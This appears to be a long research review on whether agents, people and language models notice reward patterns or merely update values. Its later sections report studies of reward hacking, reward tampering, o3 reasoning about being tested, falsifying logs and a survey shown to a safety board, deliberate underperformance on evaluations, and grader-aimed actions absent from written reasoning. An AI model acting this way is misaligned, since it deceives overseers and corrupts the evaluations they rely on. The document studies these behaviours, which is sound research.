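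With the same earlier answers in every version, Kwon and colleagues classed a combination of task and model as reward-sensitive if true scores led to better results than random scores, flipped scores and no memory. Only 14 of 360 combinations qualified, but this is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it looks. True scores improved on no memory in 147 combinations. If scores had no effect and results never tied, true scores would also beat both random and flipped scores in about 49 of these by chance. The lower count suggests many ties, which were counted as insensitivity but may have occurred because every version solved the problem.

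In programming, a model can often ignore the score because the question describes what a good program should do. In the lever task, only the reward indicates which lever is good, so a model that ignored scores in programming might still use them there. Still, the controls show that improvement over repeated attempts is not evidence of learning from reward.

Weight updates might make language models better at using their context, as they did for the recurrent network. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared the two ways of adapting in deployed agents. Its results suggest that training with verifiable rewards can refine how an agent uses its stored experience.

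### Why planning is a different matter

Research on people and animals often asks whether behaviour is *model-free* or *model-based*. A model-free agent stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose.

The traditional test is outcome devaluation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) describes an experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing when they met the lever again, although pressing had never made them ill. Extensively trained rats kept pressing, as a model-free agent would.

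The same test on the alternating levers would show whether an agent connected pulling with food, but not whether it had represented the alternation. A model-based agent could store four separate facts about lamps and levers and plan with them perfectly, yet fail on the buttons, while a model-free agent with values for "same" and "other" would keep earning rewards.

Devaluation gives researchers only one change to observe, so many researchers now use the *two-step task*, which gives them hundreds of choices. At the first step, a person chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and choosing B does the reverse. The person then makes a second choice, and the chances of a reward drift over time.

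The informative trials are those with a rare transition. If someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and wins, a simple model-free agent becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based agent switches to B, because B usually leads to *b*.

Planning hardly increases reward in the original task, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a planning agent and a model-free agent, and each won on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choices. In a simplified version with larger differences between good and bad options, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%, but the standard analysis made the model-free agent look like a planner. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise showed that small changes to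 the design can give purely model-free agents the supposed signature of planning.

Akam and colleagues confirmed that an improved analysis corrects this mistake, but two other agents still passed it. A "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last outcome and the place where it occurred as its state. It learns, for example, that A is the better choice after a reward in *a*, using the reward as a cue much as the value learner uses its lamps. A "latent-state" agent estimates which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each possibility. Neither agent looks ahead through the consequences of its actions.

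Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a model-free algorithm, yet it also had a perfectly model-based profile on a version of this task. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, and the reward-as-cue agent illustrates a possible one.

The task can also make planning look model-free. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* cites an earlier study in which people relied mostly on planning after a story explained every element of the task. Apparently model-free choices in other studies may have come from people misunderstanding the task.

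### Five signs of noticing

Researchers can look for noticing in several ways, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Sign | What it could miss | What it could wrongly count |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement | An agent that works out the rule gradually or starts using it cautiously | A simple policy with a long plateau and a sharp rise |
| Transfer to new cues | An agent that knows the rule but doubts that it applies to the new buttons | A value learner with actions described as "same" and "other" |
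| Response to information without new reward | An agent that doesn't understand or believe the information, or whose habit is too strong | An agent that never noticed the old rule but can follow an instruction |
| Verbal report | Agents without language, and knowledge that is hard to put into words | A rule guessed from the question, or inferred afterwards from the agent's own choices |
| Causal dependence on a belief | An agent that has noticed but doesn't act on it | A belief that the experimenter supplied and the agent would never have formed |

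Sudden improvement is the weakest of these signs that an agent has noticed a reward pattern, because even the two-action policy-gradient rule produces it. Transfer is a stronger sign if the researchers know how the agent represents its situation. They know this when the agent uses a table of values, but usually not when it uses a large network.

The announcement in the lever example is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who understands "the lever that paid last will go on paying" can obey it, even someone who had been pulling the right levers out of habit without noticing the alternation. A better announcement would be that the pattern is about to run at half speed, since responding correctly requires knowing what the pattern was. An agent that represents the alternation can work out that each lever will now pay twice in a row. An agent with only the habit of switching will win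 half the time, and so will one that does the opposite of its habit.

Changing an agent's belief directly, while keeping its past rewards the same, has a similar weakness. If the agent is made to believe that the levers no longer alternate and its choices change, this shows that it can use such a belief, but not that it had formed a belief about alternation on its own. Researchers therefore also need to find out what the agent believed before they intervened.

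### Whether behaviour could ever settle it

A sceptic can argue that no behavioural test will ever separate noticing from value updating:

1. A test produces only a record of situations and of the agent's choices in them.
2. For any such record, some table of stored values would produce the same choices.
3. Value updating could have produced that table without any representation of the regularity.
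4. Therefore no such record can show that the agent represented the regularity.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. A table with a separate entry for every possible history can match any finite record, although it may have to be enormous. With two levers and two outcomes, 20 pulls have about 1.1 trillion possible histories. The network that learned the two-lever problems had 48 internal units and handled episodes of 100 pulls, so it cannot have stored one value per history. It must have compressed the histories, though a running tally of wins would also compress them.

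The third premise is the weak one. A table that matches the record may exist, but it only counts if reward set its values. If researchers announce the half-speed pattern to an agent that has never met anything like it, no past reward can have fitted the table's values to the new sequence. The probability of guessing correctly on ten trials in a row is 1 in 1,024. A counterfactual test like this excludes the tables that the agent's own history could plausibly have filled in, though not every conceivable table.

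The sceptic can answer that the history may be richer than researchers think. A language model was trained on many puzzles about sequences, and its training may have rewarded it for solving similar ones. The test therefore depends on how well researchers know the training, and for a large model they often know it poorly. Even if they knew it well, a trained habit general enough to handle any new announcement about any pattern would be hard to distinguish from a representation the agent can use flexibly, and it's not obvious what further fact would separate them.

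The same reasoning applies to a model's beliefs about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measure it by changing those beliefs. They instil the beliefs through training rather than in the prompt, partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

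### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

An agent can notice what produces reward without caring about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one of them. Such an agent need not explicitly represent reward.

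He argues that if a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise and pick up the rubbish. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and they had helped produce the action. On this view, a robot that later learns about the reward button would have no particular reason to press it.

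Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. If the goal is the only red object in training, the same selection favours agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim. He does not think mathematical proofs of convergence settle the matter either, because they assume the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent could.

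Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the discussion below the essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually score higher by choosing whatever it expected to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour pursuing reward. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more plausible if there are always small differences between the reward and the task. For example, if a grader misjudges 1% of tasks in a predictable way, an agent that always does the task properly earns 99% of the possible reward, while one that does whatever the grader will reward earns all of it. As with the coins in CoinRun, even a small difference allows training to reinforce one behaviour over the other.

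Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't *necessarily* pursue reward, though some may. He argued that completing the task and getting reward happen together early in training, so an agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and is capable enough, it may avoid the situations that would teach it to want reward instead.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but meta-reinforcement learning raises a difficulty even there. Wang and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, and their frozen network followed the reward from lever to lever because reward was one of its inputs, whereas a network that had only learned to pull left would have kept pulling left. An agent trained by a model-free rule can therefore still learn to respond to reward itself. The difficulty is smaller for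 a language model trained with GRPO, because the model would have to infer what the grader rewards.

Language models also weaken one of Turner's original reasons for doubting that agents would optimise reward. He had expected agents to acquire other aims long before they could think about reward, but a pretrained model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts this and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still thinks the evidence mostly shows specification gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program, rather than attempts to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In one experiment designed to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

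Some readers doubted that the line is so clear. One suggested that models such as o3 do want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intend. Another gave the example of a model that had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. This is specification gaming if the timer is only an input to the reward function, but reward tampering if the timer is part of that function.

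## Signs of noticing tested on people

People can say what they have noticed, so researchers can compare the behavioural signs of noticing with people's own reports. In several experiments, some participants found a hidden regularity in their task while others missed it, even though both groups had much the same experience.

### Sudden switches

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to watch a cloud of moving dots and press one of two keys depending on the direction of movement. After each press, people were told whether they were correct. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people got about 60% of these trials right. The dots were orange or purple, and for the first 400 trials their colour was random. After that, the colour indicated the correct key, but the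 researchers did not tell people about the change.

To identify sudden switches, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and measured its slope at the midpoint of the rise. They also gave 20 other people a version in which the colour stayed random. They counted a person in the main group as switching suddenly if their slope was steeper than the slopes of all 20 people in the random-colour group. Of the 99 people in the main group, 49 switched suddenly. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 trials after it. The switch came on average 130 trials after the colour became useful, but the delay ranged from almost nothing to about 300 trials. The researchers fitted each person's curve separately, so averaging over people did not produce these jumps.

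Afterwards, a questionnaire asked people whether they had noticed a rule, how long it had taken them, and whether they had paid attention to colour. The answers overlapped with the behavioural measure but did not match it:

| | Reported using colour | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched abruptly | 39 | 10 |
| Did not switch abruptly | 18 | 32 |

The two measures agree for 71 people, compared with about 49 if they were unrelated. Chance probably explains only a few of the ten people who switched without reporting it. A person with nothing to notice has about a 1 in 21 chance of a steeper slope than all 20 people in the comparison group, so chance would account for about two of the 42 people who did not report using colour. The 18 people who reported using colour but showed no switch may have started using it gradually.

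People may not have needed reward to make the switch. In a separate experiment with 61 people, Löwe and colleagues replaced the feedback with instructions, and a substantial number still switched. They could have noticed that colour and direction went together without learning anything from their score.

### Networks that switch without insight

The same researchers then built 99 very small neural networks and trained them on the same task. Each network had one input for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate, and added the results:

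output = motion gate × motion weight × motion input + colour gate × colour weight × colour input

A positive output meant one key and a negative output the other. After every trial, gradient descent with a constant learning rate adjusted the weights and gates slightly to bring the output closer to the correct answer, +1 or −1. A penalty pulled the gates towards zero, and the researchers added random noise to every output and update.

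Forty-six of the 99 networks switched abruptly by the same test used for people, after an average delay of 175 trials. Their accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 66% to 86%. These networks could represent the statement "colour now matters" only through the size of two numbers.

The explanation is that noise could push the colour weight away from zero while colour was still useless, because the weight had no penalty. The colour gate did have a penalty, which held it near zero, so colour had almost no effect on the output, whatever its weight. When colour became useful, the average size of this weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge", although at that point the weight contained only accumulated noise.

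A larger weight makes it easier for the gate to open. Leaving noise aside, the colour gate grows only if

average error > penalty / (colour input × colour weight)

where the error is the distance between the output and the correct answer. The penalty was 0.07 and the typical colour input 0.22. With a weight of 1.2, the gate grows if the average error is above 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, the error has to be above 0.80, which is close to the error of a network that gives no answer at all. Once the gate starts to open, the gate and the weight each grow in proportion to the other, so their product grows faster and faster.

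Experiments on the networks support this account. When the researchers gave new networks the larger weights from the start of the colour phase, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No network switched without noise in the updates, and all of them did with enough noise. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. Networks with a penalty on the squares of the gates, or with no penalty, performed better overall but did not reproduce the human pattern, in which only some people switch and at widely different times. Switches also occurred in networks with a hidden layer of 48 units, but in only 18% of them.

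The near match between 46 networks and 49 people is weak evidence that people learn this way, because changing the noise can move the share of networks that switch anywhere from none to all. Each network was matched to one person on starting accuracy, but the networks matched to people who switched were no more likely to switch than the others. The networks do show that gradual updating can produce an abrupt, delayed and selective improvement. The two-action policy-gradient rule also produces sharp rises, but these networks also reproduce the variation between individuals that psychologists have often taken as a mark of insight.

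### Learning from cues that people cannot see

If value updating needs no noticing, people should be able to learn the value of a cue they never consciously see. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. They showed 20 people unfamiliar symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, each masked by scrambled images shown before and after it. One symbol meant that a risky response would win £1, another that it would lose £1, and a third that it would do neither. A safe response always earned nothing. The researchers told people that the outcome depended on a hidden cue and encouraged them to follow their intuition.

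By the end, people chose correctly on about 63% of the trials with a winning or losing symbol. They won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have earned nothing. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the winning ones, though nobody recognised any of them. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, rose and fell with the values and prediction errors calculated by the value rule.

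To check that the masks worked, the researchers showed people two masked symbols in a row and asked whether the symbols were the same or different. People averaged 48% correct, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts.

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, repeated the finding with a different mask. They showed an arrow pointing left or right for 10 milliseconds, followed by a shape whose cut-out centre fitted exactly around the arrow. If people accepted the gamble, one direction meant a win and the other a loss. By the end, they accepted about 65% of the winning gambles and 40% of the losing ones. In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow, drawing attention away from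 it, and people learned nothing.

Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that this kind of learning requires attention but not awareness. The distraction might instead have strengthened the mask, so that the brain processed too little of the arrow to learn from it. They think this is unlikely, because earlier work found that attention changes the strength of such masks only when the gap before the mask is longer, but they do not rule it out.

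Later experiments found no learning. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, adjusted the display time of the symbols for each person. To check awareness after every trial, they asked whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether the person had any confidence in the answer or was guessing. They excluded every trial with a correct and confident answer, and anyone who gave such answers on more than a quarter of trials. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, used a similar check.

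The table compares learning in these experiments using d′, which measures how differently people respond to winning and losing cues. A d′ of 0 is chance. For someone with no preference for either response, 0.7 corresponds to about 64% correct and 2.9 to about 93%.

| Experiment | People analysed | Showings per cue | Awareness check | Learning (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessiglione and colleagues | 20 | about 40 | same or different, before and after | about 0.7 |
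| Mastropasqua and Turatto, no distraction | 21 | 180 | arrow direction, after | 0.45 |
| Mastropasqua and Turatto, distraction | 22 | 180 | arrow direction, after | −0.02 |
| Skora and colleagues, 2022 | 27 | 60 | symmetry and confidence, every trial | 0.07 |
| Skora and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | 35 | symmetry and confidence, every trial | 0.03 |

### Why the results differ

A check before or after learning can miss occasional glimpses. Suppose people clearly saw the symbol on 26% of trials, always responded correctly on those, and guessed on the rest. They would be right 63% of the time, as in the 2008 experiment. But in the same-or-different test they would need to see both symbols. That would happen on only about 7% of trials, raising their score to about 53%. With 120 test trials, a person had to score about 59% to count as seeing the symbols, so the individual check would usually miss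 people who had such glimpses. The group's average of 48% is some evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

Some masks do allow glimpses. In the 2024 experiment, Skora and colleagues recorded correct and confident answers on 17% of the masked trials, although some of these would have been lucky guesses. Masks also differ in what they leave visible. People in the arrow experiments had seen both arrows beforehand, so they could have identified an arrow from even a fragment, whereas people in the 2008 experiment did not know what the symbols looked like.

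Checking on every trial removes the trials on which people processed the symbol best. If unconscious learning also depends on good processing, the remaining trials may be too weak to show it. The later experiments also showed each cue fewer times than the arrow experiments did, but this probably matters less, because learning in the arrow experiment seemed to be present within the first 30 showings of each cue.

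None of the samples is large, but the 2024 result is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in either positive report under these conditions. Its margin of error extends to a d′ of about 0.17, or 53% correct, so a very small effect is still possible.

The 2024 experiment also included a phase with visible symbols, in which people learned almost perfectly (d′ = 2.90). When the researchers then masked the same symbols, performance fell to chance, so people couldn't use what they had learned about a symbol without seeing it. This strengthens the case that awareness of the cue matters for choosing, but it weakens the result as a test of value updating. The obstacle may be perception, in which case the update rule never received the cue and could not have learned about it.

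In 2022, Skora and colleagues used heartbeats as an indirect measure that did not depend on people's choices. The heart normally slows more after bad news than after good. When people had seen the symbol, the gap between beats lengthened by about 23 milliseconds more after a loss than after a win. When they were unaware of the symbol, the difference was about one millisecond. The researchers take this to mean that the unseen symbols gave people no expectation about the outcome. But the evidence that people had learned from the symbols they did see was inconclusive, which weakens the contrast.

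By January 2024, the evidence had shifted against learning from unseen cues. Skora and colleagues list several studies that failed to find it, including one by Thomas Reber's group, though most come from their own laboratory. They accept that simpler learning, such as associating two stimuli without choosing an action, may be possible without awareness. A joint experiment that used the 2008 masks and timing, with a check on every trial, could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

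### Seeing everything except the rule

In masked-cue experiments, people see the reward and know that something hidden controls it. In everyday learning, people can usually see both the cue and the reward but don't know that one predicts the other. A failure to learn from masked cues is therefore weak evidence about whether people need to notice the rule.

Manley, Dayan and Diedrichsen (2014), in *When Money Is Not Enough*, tested this with reaching movements. People held a robotic arm and tried to move a cursor exactly as far as an arc-shaped target. A successful reach earned a penny. They could aim at any part of the arc, and nobody told the first 18 people that direction mattered. The chance of success rose from 20% to 80% across a band of directions 10 degrees wide. The band moved with each person's recent average direction so everyone experienced the difference. It stopped moving once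 that average was 25 degrees from the centre.

Afterwards, 13 of the 18 people showed no awareness that direction mattered, and on average they had shifted their reaches by only 0.45 degrees towards the better side. The five who had worked it out shifted by 8.2 degrees. To test whether awareness helps to cause learning, the researchers told five more people at the start that some directions might be easier than others, without saying which. This group shifted by 13.8 degrees. The result is hard to explain as fast learners becoming aware more often, so it is good evidence that knowing direction might matter can cause learning, although five people is a small group.

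The unaware people did learn slightly when the researchers created the difference in success by adding random noise to the cursor. Their reaches drifted a little towards the side with less noise. The same happened in a second experiment with 21 unaware people. When only the chance of success varied, unaware people did not learn. Manley and colleagues suggest that the motor system may prefer movements whose results it can predict, though they allow that several weak signals may have added up.

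Aware people tried a wider range of directions, which gave them more information, but the difference in learning remained after statistically controlling for this. The researchers' other explanation is that aware people know which feature of the movement to credit for a reward. The unaware people reported paying attention to speed, posture and grip. Similarly, a value learner that stores values for different speeds and grips but none for directions cannot learn to change direction deliberately, however much reward it gets.

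In *A Spatial Bias Toward Highly Rewarded Locations Is Associated With Awareness*, Sisk, Remington and Jiang found a similar divide when people chose between places on a screen. On each of 336 trials, people clicked one of eight normal letters scattered among 16 backward ones. Every normal letter on one half of the screen gave 10 or 50 points, while those on the other half usually gave 0, 5 or 10. The researchers did not tell people about this difference. In interviews across three experiments, 48 people showed some awareness of it and 24 showed none.

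The aware people came to strongly favour the better side, while the unaware people's choices averaged only 0.7% of the screen's width from the centre. This cost them money. Someone who clicked everywhere equally often would expect about 5,700 points, just short of the 6,000 needed for the first dollar. Someone who always chose the better side would expect about 10,080, enough for the five-dollar maximum.

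Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. The unaware people were just as accurate at finding normal letters, did not respond significantly faster, and had all received 50-point rewards on the better side. The evidence that they had no preference is modest, since the data were only about three times as likely under no preference as under some preference. Sisk and colleagues call for a larger sample. An earlier experiment by Nadia Lucas and colleagues, which the new task closely followed, had found learning in six unaware people. Its participants were older and touched the screen, so they may have learned a movement habit.

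People may have moved to the better side because they noticed the rule, or they may have drifted there and then noticed their own drift. The aware group already leaned slightly towards the better side in the first 42 trials, but the interview came after all 336, so it cannot show whether awareness or preference came first.

The unaware people are harder for the value-learning account to explain. After ten visits to each part of the screen, a learner that stored a value for each part, with a step size of 0.1, would estimate about 20 points for the better side and at most 3 for the other. It would strongly prefer the better side within about a hundred trials, without noticing anything. Either people don't automatically store values for places in this task, or those values have little effect on their choices.

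### Whether the slow process learns values at all

When people learn from rewards without an obvious insight, researchers have usually credited the value rule. Collins (2025) tested that assumption in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, using seven datasets with a total of 594 people. In most of the datasets, people had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Each set had two to six pictures. People can hold the answers for two or three pictures in working memory, the small store of information a person keeps in mind for a few seconds. They often cannot do this for six, so any slower learning process should then have more influence.

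The usual model combines working memory with a slow value learner. Collins looked for evidence of the value learner in people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. A value learner lowers its estimate of a key each time that key fails, so when it makes another mistake, it should tend to pick the wrong key it has tried less often. People did this in small sets, but in sets of six pictures the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, and people tended to repeat the wrong key they had pressed more often.

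A different slow process, habit, explains these errors better. Each time the person presses a key in response to a picture, the link between the two gets stronger, even if the key was wrong. This is equivalent to treating every outcome as a reward of 1 in the value rule from the first section. If every key starts at 0.33 and the step size is 0.1, two presses of the same wrong key lower a value learner's estimate for that key to 0.27, but raise its habit strength to 0.46. The fitted model can take a smaller step after an error, but that step still strengthens the link.

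On its own, the habit process only repeats earlier choices, right or wrong, so it performs at chance. It becomes useful when combined with working memory. If working memory leads a person to press the right key eight times and a wrong one twice, the habit strength of the right key rises to 0.71 and that of the wrong key only to 0.46. The habit then favours the right key, although it contains no information about reward. In simulations, the two processes together produced choices that resembled those of a value learner. The model that combined them fitted best in all six datasets with reliable feedback, and in a seventh where feedback was sometimes misleading.

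A good fit of the value rule to human choices is therefore weaker evidence of value updating than it seems. The result also means that a person who improves without finding a general rule may be remembering separate facts, such as which key worked for the last picture of a dog, and repeating the choices that worked until they become habits. Remembering such a fact involves more than adjusting a value, because the person may be able to report it, but it does not require noticing a pattern across pictures.

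Collins compared a particular set of models on one family of tasks, all with visible pictures and a few keys. A better model could still include some value learning, and the brain activity that tracks prediction errors in other experiments needs an explanation. The error patterns are harder to dismiss than the model fits, because they show directly that people learning six pictures often failed to avoid their past mistakes.

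### What people can report

Most of this evidence depends on sorting people into aware and unaware, and how they are sorted can change the result. Sisk and colleagues asked participants six increasingly specific questions, starting with whether the task was hard. Nine people said in answer to the fifth question that the gains were spread evenly over the screen. For the sixth, they were told that some earlier participants had felt that gains were more frequent on one side and were asked whether they had the same impression, and all nine agreed.

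These nine people may have had a vague impression that only a direct question could bring out, or they may have gone along with the suggestion. Their choices leaned towards the better side by 8.9% of the screen's width, compared with 21.1% for the fully aware people, which suggests that at least some of them knew something. If the interview had stopped at the fifth question, they would have joined the unaware group and raised its average lean from 0.7% to 2.9%. By the published figures, that lean would have been statistically significant and would have counted as evidence that people learn without awareness.

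A more specific question doesn't always solve the problem. At the end, Manley and colleagues told people that direction had mattered and asked them to guess which side had been better in the last block. Seven of the 13 unaware people guessed correctly, which is about what chance would produce. But a test with 13 people would often miss partial knowledge. If each had a 70% chance of being right, the group would score significantly above chance only about 42% of the time.

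People can also forget what they knew. Someone might suspect early on that purple means the left key, use the idea for a while, and not mention it an hour later. Pessiglione and colleagues note that critics of earlier research on unconscious learning objected that its questions demanded too much memory. They avoided this problem by masking their symbols, because people who cannot tell two symbols apart cannot have known, even briefly, which one paid.

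Reports can err in the opposite direction when people construct an explanation afterwards. A person who had drifted towards the left of the screen out of habit could remember clicking there and conclude during the interview that clicks there must have been rewarded more. The question about colour in the dot experiment may have prompted similar reasoning, since anyone who read it learned that colour might have been important. Some of the 57 people who reported using colour may have realised only then what they had been doing. An accurate answer at the end of an experiment therefore can't show that the person knew this when their behaviour changed.

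Asking during the task would show more precisely when people learned the rule, but the question could prompt them to notice it. Questions can also mislead people. In the 2024 masked-cue experiment, Skora and colleagues asked about symmetry after every trial and told people that it was unrelated to reward. Yet only one symbol in each pair was symmetrical, so symmetry would have identified the winning symbol perfectly. The instruction did little harm when the symbols were visible, since people learned easily, but when the symbols were masked it could have discouraged people from using a faint impression of symmetry.

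An announcement like the half-speed one for the levers could test for noticing without asking people to describe the rule. In the letter task, researchers could say before the last block that the whole reward pattern was about to rotate clockwise by a quarter turn. Someone who knew that the left side had given more reward could go straight to the top, before receiving any new reward. None of these experiments included such a test. The nearest was in the dot experiment, where Löwe and colleagues told people before the final block to use colour, but even people who hadn't noticed the rule could follow that instruction.

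## Signs of noticing tested on language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers something close to a report made during the task. Most people in the reward experiments described what they knew only at the end. Some of the models' reasoning is about scoring. For example, a model asked to fix a program may write about whether hidden tests will run afterwards, or whether anyone will check how it got its result.

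In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI calls this metagaming, after the tabletop gaming term for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. OpenAI uses the word for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, whether or not the model is right.

### More reasoning about the grader

OpenAI measured metagaming during a part of o3's training that rewarded capabilities and came before any safety training. It tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or disobey. The share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no such scenarios. The model never wrote this on difficult engineering tasks, but broader reasoning about scoring and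 oversight became more common there too.

Longer reasoning could have produced the rise in metagaming, since a model that writes more has more chances to mention it. OpenAI checked this in a scenario called Log Falsification, where readings exceed a legal limit and the model faces penalties unless it reports false ones. Metagaming rose steadily there while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

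The model's actions changed much less than its reasoning. In another scenario, the model privately fills in a survey about possible upgrades, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers show too much desire for power. The model reasoned more and more about oversight and about what might earn reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start, and the rate was high throughout. In many other scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions (those the developers would not want) rose or stayed high.

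One comparison suggests that this reasoning depended on what was at stake and was not just a habit of mentioning tests. In both versions, OpenAI told the model that it was taking a test. The first version said that a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the second, a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version.

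The increase probably reflects inclination more than ability. When OpenAI asked the model afterwards to tell tests from real use, later checkpoints did not do significantly better than early ones.

### What written reasoning can leave out

The same policy writes the reasoning and the answer, and GRPO reinforces them together. A grader that checks only the answer gives no extra reward for an accurate account of why the model chose it, so training can reinforce reasoning that had little influence on the answer.

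This makes the rise from 2% to 20.6% hard to interpret. Suppose a model's internal processing takes account of a possible test in 40% of scenarios throughout training. If the model writes this down in 5% of those scenarios at first and in about half of them later, the written rate rises from 2% to about 20% without any increase in awareness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had the same problem comparing models before and after training in reasoning. The trained models wrote more often about facts that would help them game a task, but the researchers could not tell whether the models also took more account of them.

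Models also tailor their actions to what the grader would presumably reward, without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from the same o3 run on scenarios designed to reveal this behaviour. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contain such an action with no written reasoning about graders. The share could be much higher, because some transcripts that discuss the grader may end in an action not aimed at the grader.

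Even when a model reasons at length about scoring, that reasoning may not explain what it does next. In OpenAI's transcripts, the model proposes several theories about what the task rewards, switches between them, and then acts. It uses "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably. During the run, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to oversight, which reviewers discovered only by reading many transcripts. OpenAI concludes that reviewers cannot simply read the reasoning before a misaligned action to learn why the model took it.

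Later training can also remove the written evidence. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint of this stretch with the released o3, which had gone through safety training:

| Scenario | Metagaming, last checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, last checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

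In Log Falsification, the model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or to give the approved answer without writing about the grader. Either explanation would fit the figures in the first row, and OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish them. In the other scenario, metagaming and misaligned actions both became more common. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

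### Models that describe their own habits

Researchers can also ask a model about itself. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour and found that the models could then describe that behaviour, although none of the examples did. A model trained to choose risky gambles, for instance, described itself as preferring risk to safety.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a network that produces such reports. They used a rank-1 change to a single layer. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, and in a rank-1 change, each entry changes by the product of one number for its row and one for its column. For a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers therefore specify the change to all million entries. The altered layer adds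 one fixed direction to its output, in proportion to how well its input matches one pattern.

The table shows the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly. In the word game, the model has to get a person to say a secret word without saying it first.

| Trained behaviour | Rank-1 change to one layer | Larger change to every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
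| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Word game, secret word "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Word game, secret word "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues then added a single fixed vector to the network's internal activity without changing its weights. With the best vector for each behaviour, the models described themselves about as well as they had after the rank-1 change. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and neither had much effect on the other behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore doubt that the models have a single, general self-awareness.

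The results also fit a simpler explanation than self-examination. A vector that makes the model favour anything associated with risk would make it both choose the risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The report would then be true because the vector caused both the report and the behaviour, not because the model had observed its own choices. One check would be to ask the model what most other people prefer. If that answer also moved towards risk, the vector would be changing the model's answers about risk in general.

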